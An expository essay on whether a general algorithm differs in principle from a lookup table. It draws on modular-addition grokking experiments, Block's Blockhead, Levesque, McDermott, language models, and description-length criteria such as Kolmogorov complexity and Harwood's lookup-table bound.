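# Is there a principled difference between a general algorithm and a lookup table?

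## What lookup tables, algorithms and trained networks are

A lookup table stores a separate entry for each input, so changing one entry changes the answer to that input only. A general algorithm is a fixed procedure that uses shared steps to give the right answer for every input in its domain, the set of inputs it is supposed to work for. Most people learn both at school. They memorize a table of products up to ten times ten, and they learn long multiplication, an algorithm that works for numbers of any length. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that memorizing the table is odd, since pupils could get the same answers from a principle.

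In cases like these, the two are easy to tell apart. It is harder when the number of inputs is finite, when someone has compressed the table, or when a rule holds only for inputs of a familiar kind. Neural networks have also made the question practical. An engineer who writes a program knows whether it computes its answers or looks them up. But nobody writes the inner workings of a neural network line by line, and a long record of correct answers does not show how the network reaches them.

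### Functions and procedures

In mathematics, a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the standard definition, a set of ordered pairs in which no input appears with two different outputs. Functions that pair the same inputs with the same outputs are therefore the same function. A procedure is a way of getting from the input to the output, and many procedures can compute the same function. The entry's example is the pair of rules x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1. They necessarily give the same value for every number, but they are different rules because the second takes an extra step.

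Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, uses a similar pair to ask what goes on inside a network. One procedure for turning the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 into the outputs 4, 6, 8 and 10 doubles the input and then adds two (2x + 2). Another adds one and then doubles the sum, which is 2(x + 1). Given the input 3, the first computes 6 before reaching 8, and the second computes 4. A table with four entries produces the same four outputs without computing any intermediate value. If 5 is a legitimate input, it distinguishes the table from the formulas, because the table has no entry for it. The two formulas give the same output for every input, so anyone who wants to know which of them a machine uses has to look at something other than its outputs.

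### Every finite procedure has a matching table

If a procedure gives an answer for each of finitely many inputs, we can run it on every input and record the answers. The resulting list is a lookup table that agrees with the procedure over the whole domain. This is true however the procedure works, so an examiner who sees only the answers cannot tell the procedure from its table, even by trying every input.

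Computer scientists have a constructive version of this result. The textbook chapter *Syntactic sugar, and computing every function* (2019), from *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, builds a table out of logic gates, simple electronic parts that take two binary digits and return one. The main component is a selector, which receives a list of stored values and an address in binary. The first digit of the address picks one half of the list, the next digit picks one half of what remains, and so on until a single value is left. To compute any function, the builder stores the function's outputs in the list and uses the input as the address. The chapter proves that every function from n binary digits to m binary digits can be computed by a network of at most c × m × 2ⁿ gates, where c is a fixed constant.

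That bound doubles with each extra digit of input. Some functions need far fewer gates. For example, about 9n are enough to add two n-digit binary numbers. So the theorem shows that a table can handle any finite task, but some tasks can be done with something much smaller. One of the criteria below starts from the number of bits a table takes.

The selector in this construction computes, so computing can't be what distinguishes an algorithm from a table. The selector runs the same halving steps for every input, and those steps are shared in the sense that the definition of an algorithm requires. The whole device is a table because its answers are stored in separate places, so a technician could change any one of them without changing the others.

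No finite table can cover an infinite domain such as the addition of all whole numbers, because some pairs of numbers will be too large for it. But this is of limited use for telling an algorithm from a table, since every test and every machine is finite. Even an adder made of gates has a fixed number of input wires, and according to the textbook, handling longer numbers takes a new network for each length.

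### Addition modulo 113

The running example is addition modulo 113, because anyone can write out both its table and its rule in full. The rule is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares this kind of sum to reading a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 60 + 70 comes to 17. The inputs are pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112, so the complete table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells, while the rule fits on one line.

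The example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on a random 30 percent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. For their own runs with this split, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) report 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) still treats the example as a canonical benchmark.

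Janati and colleagues also built a pure lookup table for comparison. It stores the right answers to the 3,830 training pairs. On every other pair it scores all 113 possible answers equally and breaks the tie by choosing the smallest, 0. Over five random splits, the table got between 68 and 81 of the 8,939 test pairs right, all of them pairs whose correct answer is 0. That is roughly 0.8 to 0.9 percent, about the same as random guessing, which would be right one time in 113.

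A test on unseen pairs easily distinguishes the rule from a table of the training pairs, but not from a table of all 12,769 pairs, which would also score 100 percent. The training pairs alone don't determine that the function is addition. Each of the 8,939 remaining cells could hold any of 113 numbers, so 113 to the power 8,939 different functions agree with addition on every training pair, a figure with more than 18,000 digits. If a network trained on those pairs ends up with addition, something besides the fit to the examples must have led it to that function.

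### What training does to a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes its input as a list of numbers, multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed operation (such as replacing negative values with zero), and repeats these steps several times. The calculation ends with a score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. For addition modulo 113, there are 113 scores. Nanda and colleagues use a single-layer version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Janati and colleagues use nearly the same design, and their formula for its size gives 226,048 weights.

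The network's weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. A program runs the network on the training examples, sums up its errors in one number, the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues, the program repeats this 40,000 times. Researchers use the held-out data, here the other 8,939 pairs, only to check what the network does with examples it was not trained on.

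A network with low loss on its training examples may have stored the answers or learned a rule for computing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows this with sums modulo 5. Suppose the training set holds three facts: 1 + 2 gives 3, 1 + 4 gives 0, and 3 + 4 gives 2. A lookup table of these facts and the rule of addition modulo 5 both have zero training loss, but only the rule gives 1 for the unseen pair 2 + 4. In the larger example, the network has 226,048 weights and only 3,830 answers to fit, so it has ample room to store them. A later section covers experiments on whether networks of this kind store answers or compute them.

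The training support is the part of the domain from which training examples could have been drawn. With a random split, it is the entire grid, because any pair could have landed in the training set. Zhao accordingly describes the held-out pairs as "missing entries of a finite table" and sees no shift in distribution between training and test. A network that gets these pairs right has generalized beyond its training examples, but only within the training support.

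If the experimenter instead drew training pairs only from the numbers 0 to 56, no sum would exceed 112, and the clock would never wrap around. Ordinary addition and addition modulo 113 give the same answer for all 3,249 of those pairs, but different answers for 100 + 90, which is 190 in ordinary addition and 77 modulo 113. That pair is out-of-distribution, the usual term for inputs or situations unlike those in training. Both kinds of addition are valid rules, so a network that learns a rule may not have learned the intended one.

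### Looking inside

Since answers alone settle so little, many researchers examine the network's internal parts for a circuit, the subset that causally produces a given behaviour. (This sense of "circuit" is unrelated to the logic gates above.) They usually disable or replace a part and see whether the behaviour changes. A circuit that passes such tests is evidence about the procedure, but Zhao cautions that several circuits can have the same inputs and outputs, and that preserving the behaviour does not prove that an explanation is the only one.

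This method rests on the view that a network carries out an algorithm if it has parts corresponding to the algorithm's steps. For example, a network that computes 2(x + 1) should have a part that represents x + 1. Morrison objected in 2024 that researchers had found such parts for only a handful of tasks, and proposed identifying a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns new tasks. Turning 2x + 2 into 4x + 2 means changing one number, and turning it into 4x + 4 means changing two. If the network instead computes 2(x + 1), 4x + 4 requires one change, because it equals 4(x + 1), and 4x + 2 requires two. A network that had memorized four outputs would have to change all four in either case, so it would learn neither new task faster than the other.

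Morrison tried this on two small networks of identical design that started from different random weights. Both learned the function 2x + 2. In further training, one was quicker to learn 4x + 4 and related functions, and the other was quicker to learn 4x + 2 and its relatives. On Morrison's account, the first network does not implement the algorithm 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), while the second does not implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2. With only two networks, this is little more than an illustration, and anyone who doubts that learning speed reveals the algorithm can take the result to be only about learning speed. It does show that two networks can fit the same function and differ in a way that only later training reveals.

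### Why the difference matters

Two systems can agree on every test and still give different answers to later inputs. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels, so that there was no rule to find. Networks that started from different weights learned the same labels but made different predictions on new images. Networks that had learned to generalize did not diverge in this way. Unlike a paper table, which has a blank where an entry is missing, a memorizing network always produces some output, and there may be no sign that the output is unfounded.

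A system's record of past answers is evidence about how it will handle a new input if shared steps produced those answers, because the same steps will process the new input. If each answer came from a separate entry, the record is no evidence about inputs that have no entry. Good conduct in familiar situations raises the same problem, since it may come from one general aim or from many separate habits. A system can also combine the two. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes networks that learn the common pattern in their data and memorize the exceptions.

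Five criteria are on offer for drawing the line where answers on the tested inputs do not:

- Description length: an algorithm takes far fewer bits to write down than the full list of its answers, and a table does not.
- Time and memory: an algorithm works out each answer when the input arrives, while a table spends memory on stored answers and saves the time.
- Counterfactual coverage: with an algorithm, the right answer would have come out for any input in the domain, including those that nobody ever presents.
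- Extrapolation: an algorithm goes on giving right answers outside the training support.
- Shared internal structure: in an algorithm the same parts do the work for many inputs, so that altering one part alters many answers together.

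## Thought experiments about a table that holds every conversation

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes described reason as a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a machine's organs each need a special arrangement for each action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* reports his two tests for telling machines from people. Descartes thought it inconceivable that a mere machine could answer meaningfully whatever anyone said to it, and "for all practical purposes impossible" for a machine to have enough organs to act in all the contingencies of life as reason makes people act. The second claim is only about how many organs a machine could have, so it leaves open what to make of a machine that did have one for every occasion. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine for conversation.

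### Block's machine

The setting is the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacks a definition of intelligence, in the spirit of this test, as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

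A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a very large team that keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team writes that party as a definite character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the finished list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine then keeps only the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A more compact version arranges the strings as a tree. Each thing the judge might say has one prepared reply, and below that reply are branches for everything the judge might say next.

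The machine takes the whole conversation so far as its input and has a stored reply for each conversation, so it is a lookup table. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. He infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave identically on all actual and possible inputs, and still only one of them might be intelligent. Aunt Bertha's table has a reply to every remark a judge could make within the hour, including remarks that no judge will ever make. A later section discusses how much this counterfactual coverage matters.

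Block anticipates the objection that the table would be too large to build, and estimates that an hour's test would take about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible, whether or not anyone could build it. To the objection that the table works only for a test of limited length, he replies that people die, so they can't pass an unlimited test either. He concedes that if we ignore death, boredom and limits on memory, a person could presumably go on for ever and the table could not. But he adds that nobody can state this idealization without talking about inner mechanisms, which a behaviourist wants to avoid. The concession doesn't weaken Block's argument, but it does show that a table, unlike an algorithm, needs new entries to carry on.

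On Block's view, running an algorithm is not enough to make a system intelligent. He also imagines a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body. It would solve the same equations repeatedly and store no replies, and Block thinks it is also arguably unintelligent. So knowing whether a system is intelligent would not be enough to determine whether it is a table.

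Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but rejects Block's explanation. Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault, not its inner processes. On this reading, the example supports a version of behaviourism, and the inner processes may be chaotic for the purposes of psychology, an idea taken from Wittgenstein. This argument requires the machine to behave differently from an intelligent speaker, and Block stipulates that it does not within a single test. It does differ outside a single test, because the table has no replies after the one-hour limit, and in the tree version two judges who typed the same remarks would get identical answers. Repetition is weak evidence, though, since any deterministic program restarted from the same state will also repeat itself, so the remaining difference is what happens after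 the time limit.

### The summation room

Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) challenges John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Levesque substitutes a task that is simple enough to inspect. He imagines a person who cannot add, alone in a room with a book. The person receives messages that each contain twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum.

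Book A is a pure table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The reader uses the numbers in the message to find the entry that gives their sum. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this reader is not adding. But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. Book B is more like a pamphlet, with a ten-by-ten grid of the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

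Book B also contains a table, and Levesque asks what happens as that table grows. Book D has a 100 by 100 grid and handles the columns two at a time. Book C comes with a device that holds the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the reader uses it repeatedly to work through the list of twenty numbers. Levesque counts both as addition, with larger "digits" than usual. But he would not call it adding if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers and the reader looked up the answer on the device in one step. The same store of sums is part of an algorithm in one task and a lookup table in the other. The difference is whether the procedure splits the input into pieces and reuses the store on them. A trivial change to the instructions also lets a reader of Book B handle longer lists, which Book A's fixed number of pages does not allow.

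Levesque infers that anyone who reliably gets these sums right must be adding, because the table is physically impossible. Storing part of it would not help, since even with 10²⁰ stored answers, the chance that a random list is among them is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. The inference fails for small tasks such as addition modulo 113, whose complete table would fit easily on any phone. Conversation would need a far larger table. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who calculated how much information space and time can hold, reports in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorizing machine could pass a Turing Test of at most a few seconds. (Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, emphasizes the exponential growth of such tables, discussed in the section on time and memory.) But a partial table would be more useful in conversation than in the summation room, because people ask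 many of the same things, while the lists of digits are random.

### McDermott's reply

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) disputes the verdict itself, arguing that if a program could model Aunt Bertha well enough to have mental states, the table could be a version of that program and have them too.

He first insists that the table be exhaustive. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A slot that stored the name would let one part of the tree serve for every possible name, but a program with such slots is no longer a plain table. Without these savings the tree is enormous. If the judge may type 500 characters per turn, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible inputs. Restricting the judge mostly to common words brings this down to about 10³⁶⁷. For comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about 2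 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any particle. With roughly 50 exchanges in the hour, McDermott arrives at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. (Fifty times 367 is really 18,350, but nothing turns on the difference.)

McDermott also bans tables that people have written, because such a table only passes on their thoughts. If an actor playing Aunt Bertha answers the judge live, no machine is taking the test. Instead, 10³⁶⁷ actors could each prepare a reply to one possible next remark, and the judge would receive the reply prepared for the remark he actually made. He would still be talking to actors, only with a delay. The actors could then work two remarks ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole tree before the conversation started. McDermott sees no credible point at which the delay becomes long enough to make a difference.

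The ban does not affect Block's argument, because he says in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent and its processing just as elementary. Pruss (2024) likewise observes that the table requires only that there be a fact about what a given person would answer at each point, not that anyone know it.

McDermott next argues that a tree of replies does not reveal how the machine works. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. The conversation tree describes such a machine, with a state for each node. Any computer that runs for an hour is also a finite-state machine, because it can pass through only finitely many states in that time. If it keeps track of a conversation, it will almost certainly never return to an earlier state, so its diagram is a tree as well. Fewer than 60,000 bits are enough to give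 every node its own label. The label might be a bare address, or it might encode beliefs, such as the judge's name and the current topic. The tree is the same in both cases, and the machines differ only in the circuitry that gets from one label to the next.

McDermott offers a theorem about the remaining case, the machine that really does search a list. He assumes that some program models Aunt Bertha successfully. The program repeatedly reads a remark, works out a reply from its store of beliefs, types the reply and updates the beliefs, until a clock stops it after an hour. McDermott proves that a series of changes, none of which affects what the program types within the hour, turns this loop into a list of tests equivalent to Block's table.

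One kind of change is loop unrolling, which replaces some of a loop's repetition with copies of the repeated step. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, do this to make programs run faster. In McDermott's example, a program has to perform a step A some number of times. While at least three repetitions remain, the unrolled version performs A three times in a row before looping back. For seven repetitions, it performs A three times, then three more, then once. The program still works for any number of repetitions, so unrolling alone does not bring it closer to a table.

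To get a table, we also need a limit on the number of rounds and a list of every possible input. A much smaller program than Aunt Bertha's shows this. It reads binary digits one at a time, and after each digit it prints 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. To do this, it adds the new digit to its last result (0 at the start) and takes the remainder after dividing by 2. Each session lasts three digits.

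1. Unroll the loop: write the working line three times, once for each digit, and remove the instruction to repeat.
2. Anticipate the inputs: after each digit, split the program into a branch for 0 and a branch for 1, each with its own copy of everything that follows. This makes 2 copies of the line for the first digit, 4 for the second and 8 for the third, or 14 in all.
3. Work out the answers: each branch fixes the digits, so we can do its sums now. For the digits 1, 0, 1 the results are 1, 1 and 0. Replace every copy of the line with an instruction to print its result.
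4. Flatten the branches into one list of 14 entries, such as "if the digits so far are 1, 0, 1, print 0".

McDermott's proof does the same, with about 10³⁶⁷ branches for each remark and any random numbers drawn in advance. The conversion removes the program's store of beliefs. The original program might record in one place that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, but in the final list the reply "Herb" appears in a huge number of separate entries.

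### Does any step make the difference?

McDermott asks at what point the intelligent program stops being intelligent as it is turned into the table. Its replies stay the same throughout, and he finds no plausible point. He concludes that the table might be an optimized program "with the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan".

Arguments that proceed by small steps are risky. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to matter, yet a heap is different from a single grain. McDermott uses this form of argument twice, with opposite results. He goes by small steps from live actors to a finished tree, which he disqualifies as a mere recording, and from a program to a finished tree, which he is ready to credit with a mind. The two trees could have identical entries and differ only in their histories.

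The two trees also have fairly similar histories. Once a branch fixes the judge's remark and the program's beliefs, computing the reply in advance amounts to running the program on that remark. The finished table therefore records the program's conversations, much as the other tree records the actors'. McDermott says that the transformations have no mental states, and that may be true of the rules for rewriting code. But if the code that gets run along the way has mental states when it runs in the test, it is harder to deny that it has them here.

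For the narrower question of tables and algorithms, the small example allows an exact comparison.

| Version of the program | Lines that print, for 3 digits | Lines that print, for 50 digits | What a fourth digit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | 1 | Raise the limit from 3 to 4 |
| Unrolled | 3 | 50 | Add one copy of the line |
| Branched | 14 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | Add 16 copies of the line |
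| Answers worked out | 14 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | Work out 16 answers and add them |

All four versions behave identically for three digits, as McDermott's theorem requires. Unrolling lengthens the program in proportion to the number of rounds, while branching lengthens it exponentially. If the session runs past its limit, the loop needs one new number, but the final list has no answer for a fourth digit and no line that could compute one.

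The programs also differ in how many answers a mistake in one line can affect. In the loop, a mistake in the working line can affect any of the 14 answers. In the unrolled program, a mistake in the third copy can affect 8. After branching, a mistake in a copy for the first digit can affect 7, and a mistake in a copy for the third digit can affect only 1. Once the answers have replaced the sums, every mistake affects exactly one answer, which is characteristic of a lookup table.

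A programmer could replace the sums one at a time, and halfway through, the program would be part table and part algorithm. So McDermott's argument shows that there is no sharp boundary, but not that there is no distinction, because at every stage we can count how many answers depend on each part, and that number falls from 14 to 1. He may still be right about intelligence, if it depends only on what a system would reply within the hour.

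### Blockhead and language models

Philosophers now call Block's machine Blockhead. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose treating "language models are Blockheads" as the null hypothesis, the assumption that evidence has to overturn. They take it seriously because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote, was probably trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and neural networks can memorize millions of answers that follow no rule. If a test question was in the training data, a model may answer it from memory. But Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Blockheads, because the models can also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs.

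By McDermott's and Shieber's figures, no language model could be a complete Blockhead, but one might still have a partial table and some way of matching a new remark to a stored one. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether these models run entirely on memorization and "stochastic table look-up" or partly on representations, which are internal states that stand in for features of the world or of the text. For Yetman, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that holds up when conditions change slightly, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Altering the state, as researchers do when they look for circuits, should then change the behaviour to match.

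Aunt Bertha's program would pass such a test. If someone changed "Herb" to "Harold" in its store of beliefs, its replies about her husband would change accordingly. The table has no single place to make that change. Yetman argues that at least some of language models' behaviour depends on representations. Later sections look at experiments of this kind.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses Blockhead to test a numerical measure. A table with a reply for every 100-word conversation, in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. The measure rises only with the logarithm of the number of different outputs. That logarithm is about 1,300 here, and the paper puts the table's "intelligence density" at about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, however convincing its replies are.

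## Description length as the criterion

A conversation table like Blockhead's is enormous, so a judge could exclude it by limiting the size of the machine. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports a similar proposal by Dowe, who argued that a machine taking the Turing Test should also need a compressed representation of its subject. The idea also applies to simpler tasks such as addition, where a table gets longer with every sum it covers but a rule stays the same length.

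### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The name comes from the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who published the definition in 1965, although Ray Solomonoff had the idea several years earlier, as Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) recount in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*

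For addition modulo 113, x can be the list of all 12,769 answers in a fixed order. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82, bits. The whole list therefore takes about 87,000 bits. This line in the programming language Python generates the same list (the % sign takes the remainder):

`[(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]`

The line has 51 characters, which is 408 bits at eight bits per character. That is less than 1/200 the length of the list.

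Very few tables allow such a saving, as a counting argument shows. There are 113 to the power 12,769 ways to fill the grid, or about 2⁸⁷⁰⁸⁷. Fewer than 2⁸⁷⁰⁰⁰ binary strings, and therefore programs, are shorter than 87,000 bits, and each program prints at most one table. So fewer than one table in 10²⁶ has a program shorter than 87,000 bits, even though that would save only about 87 bits.

Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the list of answers, so it is the same whether a machine stores the list or computes it. To classify a machine, we have to compare the length of the program it runs with the length of the list. A machine that stores all 12,769 answers separately uses 87,000 bits for a list that a 408-bit program can generate.

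The measure also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Any program can be moved to a second language by adding an interpreter, a program in the second language that carries out instructions written in the first. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of an interpreter, for any string. This difference hardly matters for long strings, but it can decide the result for short ones. An interpreter of 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, is longer than the whole table for modulo 113, but only 1% as long as the 10-million-bit table for modulo 1,000. Someone could also design a language with a one-letter command that prints the addition table, or any other table, so the comparison is only informative if people choose the language before they see the table.

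For the smallest tasks the table is the shorter program, even in ordinary Python. On a clock with 10 hours, the 100 answers take 332 bits and the matching line of code takes 384. With 11 hours the answers take 419 bits, and the line is no longer than before. (These figures leave out the instructions for reading the table.)

A further difficulty is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, find the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print it. But that string would then have a program of little more than 10,000 bits, so its complexity could not exceed a million. Any program that prints a table gives an upper limit on the table's complexity, but a short program may exist even if nobody has found one.

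### The smallest possible table

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, avoids this difficulty by using only the length of the running program. He imagines a sealed box containing a program of known length, and asks how many right answers it must give before we can be sure it is not a lookup table. He defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of each input and each output and searches the list for the input it receives. The entries may be encoded, with a decoder to recover the original strings, so the definition includes compressed tables.

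The bound comes from finding the shortest possible code for the entries:

1. Count inputs and outputs together as m entries. If the i-th distinct string occurs nᵢ times and its codeword has lᵢ bits, the table takes Σ nᵢlᵢ bits.
2. The program must be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. Any code that allows this satisfies the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1, which limits how many codewords can be short.
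3. Under that limit, the total is smallest when lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), so that frequent strings get short codewords. The table then takes Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) bits.
4. If the n inputs and n outputs are all different strings, then m = 2n and every nᵢ is 1. The minimum is 2n log₂(2n) bits.

A lookup table for 502 such pairs needs at least 1,004 × 9.97, or about 10,011 bits, so a 10,000-bit program that gets them all right is not a lookup table. For 501 pairs the minimum is about 9,989 bits, which does not quite rule out a table, though in practice the decoder and search instructions would also need room. Harwood's own example is a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever it receives. About 31,500 correct answers rule out a table. Repeated outputs lower the bound, so he advises testers to choose inputs whose outputs differ.

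The general formula gives about 287,000 bits for the complete table of addition modulo 113, more than three times the 87,000 bits that the answers need. Most of the difference comes from storing the inputs, which a real table can avoid. In static retrieval, a data structure has to return the right value for each of n known inputs but may return anything for other inputs, so it does not need to store the inputs. *Static Retrieval Revisited* (2025) gives the theoretical minimum for values of v bits as nv bits. With ten-bit values, 10,000 bits could hold the values for nearly 1,000 inputs. The figure of 502 thus depends on Harwood's definition, and nv is the safer minimum for excluding stored answers of every kind.

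Showing that a program is too short to be a table does not identify the program. Harwood notes that the box may contain a different function that agrees with the expected one on the tested inputs. For example, ordinary addition agrees with addition modulo 113 on small numbers and has a shorter program. A program long enough to be a table may also be a badly written algorithm, so length alone cannot show that a program is a table.

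### Decoders, hybrids and rows

In the comments under the post, one reader called the distinction somewhat arbitrary, because Harwood allows a table to come with a decoder and the decoder might do the computing. For example, a table could pair each number with a copy of itself, and a decoder could add 2 to the copy before printing it. The program would have a row for every input, but the decoder would do the arithmetic. Harwood replied that his derivation compresses only the table part of the program, and that even in a compressed table we can point to a row and say which input and output it stands for. This protects the bound, because separate codewords for 2n strings take up 2n log₂(2n) bits whatever the decoder does with them, but it doesn't show that a program with rows gets its answers from those rows.

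The same reader described a program that can check answers but not work them out, so it tries every possible answer until one passes. Harwood thought that such a program must already have calculated the answer to check it. Division modulo 113 is a counterexample. To divide a by b, a program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches a number whose product with b equals a modulo 113. It checks each number by multiplying, without first calculating the quotient. Judged by length, this program is plainly an algorithm, since a few lines handle every pair, although it wastes running time.

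The reader also gave the example of a program that reduces x modulo N and then looks up the result, and Harwood accepts that such hybrids exist. Because many inputs share each remainder, the first step does more than encode the input, and no part of the program belongs to one input alone. He illustrates this with a program that takes the last digit of a whole number and looks up that digit's square in a table of ten entries. It has a fixed length and is right for every whole number, so he counts it as really computing the function. An adder for modulo 113 could work similarly, by adding the two numbers normally and looking up the remainder in a list of the 225 possible sums. The list takes about 1,500 bits, which puts the hybrid between the 408-bit line and the 87,000-bit table. Harwood also agreed with the reader that anyone who wants to rule out tables anywhere in a program can count only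 the distinct outputs, of which there are 113 here.

A broader objection is that calculating a function is, for most practical purposes, just a very good way to compress its table. Harwood grants that this is true by definition for someone who cares only about inputs and outputs. But he thinks how a system produces its outputs matters, because an AI system that has stored its answers may behave differently in new environments from one that computes them. When there are more possible inputs than a program could store, a table must give a wrong answer or no answer for some of them. He accepts that little distinction remains when a table covers a complete finite domain.

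That concedes too much, because the complete table for modulo 113 is two hundred times as long as the line of Python and harder to adapt, even though their outputs are the same. To get a clock with 114 hours, a programmer changes one number in three places in the line, but has to correct 6,328 entries in the table and add 227. The commenter was right, however, that knowing which algorithm a box runs usually helps more in predicting what it will do than knowing whether it uses a table.

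Harwood's proposal to look for a row for each input fits the plain tables of the previous sections, but it misses some ways of storing answers. *Fully-Dynamic Space-Efficient Dictionaries and Filters with Constant Number of Memory Accesses* (2019) mentions retrieval structures built from systems of linear equations. A small example has three inputs, A, B and C, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and a memory of three bits, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Each answer is the remainder of a sum after division by 2: s₁ + s₂ for A, s₂ + s₃ for B, and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ for C. Each of the eight possible sets of answers has exactly one setting of the bits that produces it, so the builder can store any set of answers. But flipping s₂ changes all three answers, and to change the answer to A alone, the builder has to flip both s₂ and s₃.

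This device has no rows, so on the strict definition it is not a lookup table. But it also has no rule for the answers. It just uses three bits of memory to store three arbitrary bits of information. Every further input with an arbitrary answer will need another bit, whereas a general algorithm covers new inputs without getting longer. Growth in length is therefore a better sign of stored answers than rows are. Rows instead indicate whether someone can correct one answer without changing the others.

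### Rule and exceptions

Many systems follow a rule most of the time and store the exceptions. Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to these systems because it is a single total. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* that it mixes structure with randomness. Suppose someone fills in the modulo 113 grid correctly and then overwrites 100 randomly chosen cells with random wrong answers. A program for the damaged grid needs 408 bits for the rule, about 840 to say which cells are wrong, and about 680 for the wrong answers. A grid that followed a more complicated rule without exceptions could have the same total of roughly 1,930 bits.

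A two-part description separates the regularities in the data, which form the model, from whatever else is needed to recover the data exactly. Elmoznino and colleagues compare the model to a library of reusable functions and the second part to the rest of the program, which uses that library. Semenov and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time. Suppose 1,000 tosses are recorded as ones and zeros. The model part states the number of ones, which reflects the coin's bias and takes about 10 bits. The second part gives the sequence's position in an ordered list of all sequences with that many ones, which captures the random order of the tosses and takes about 913 bits. Together they take about 77 bits fewer than writing out the tosses.

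Kolmogorov took the model to be a finite set S that contains the data. Picking out one member of S takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. His structure function shows how far a given number of bits spent on the model can reduce this second part:

hₓ(k) = the smallest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

For the damaged grid, three of the possible models are:

| Model | Bits to describe the model | Bits to pick out the grid | Total |
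|---|---|---|---|
| All ways of filling the grid | very few | about 87,000 | about 87,000 |
| Grids that differ from addition in exactly 100 cells | about 410 | about 1,520 | about 1,930 |
| This grid alone | about 1,930 | 0 | about 1,930 |

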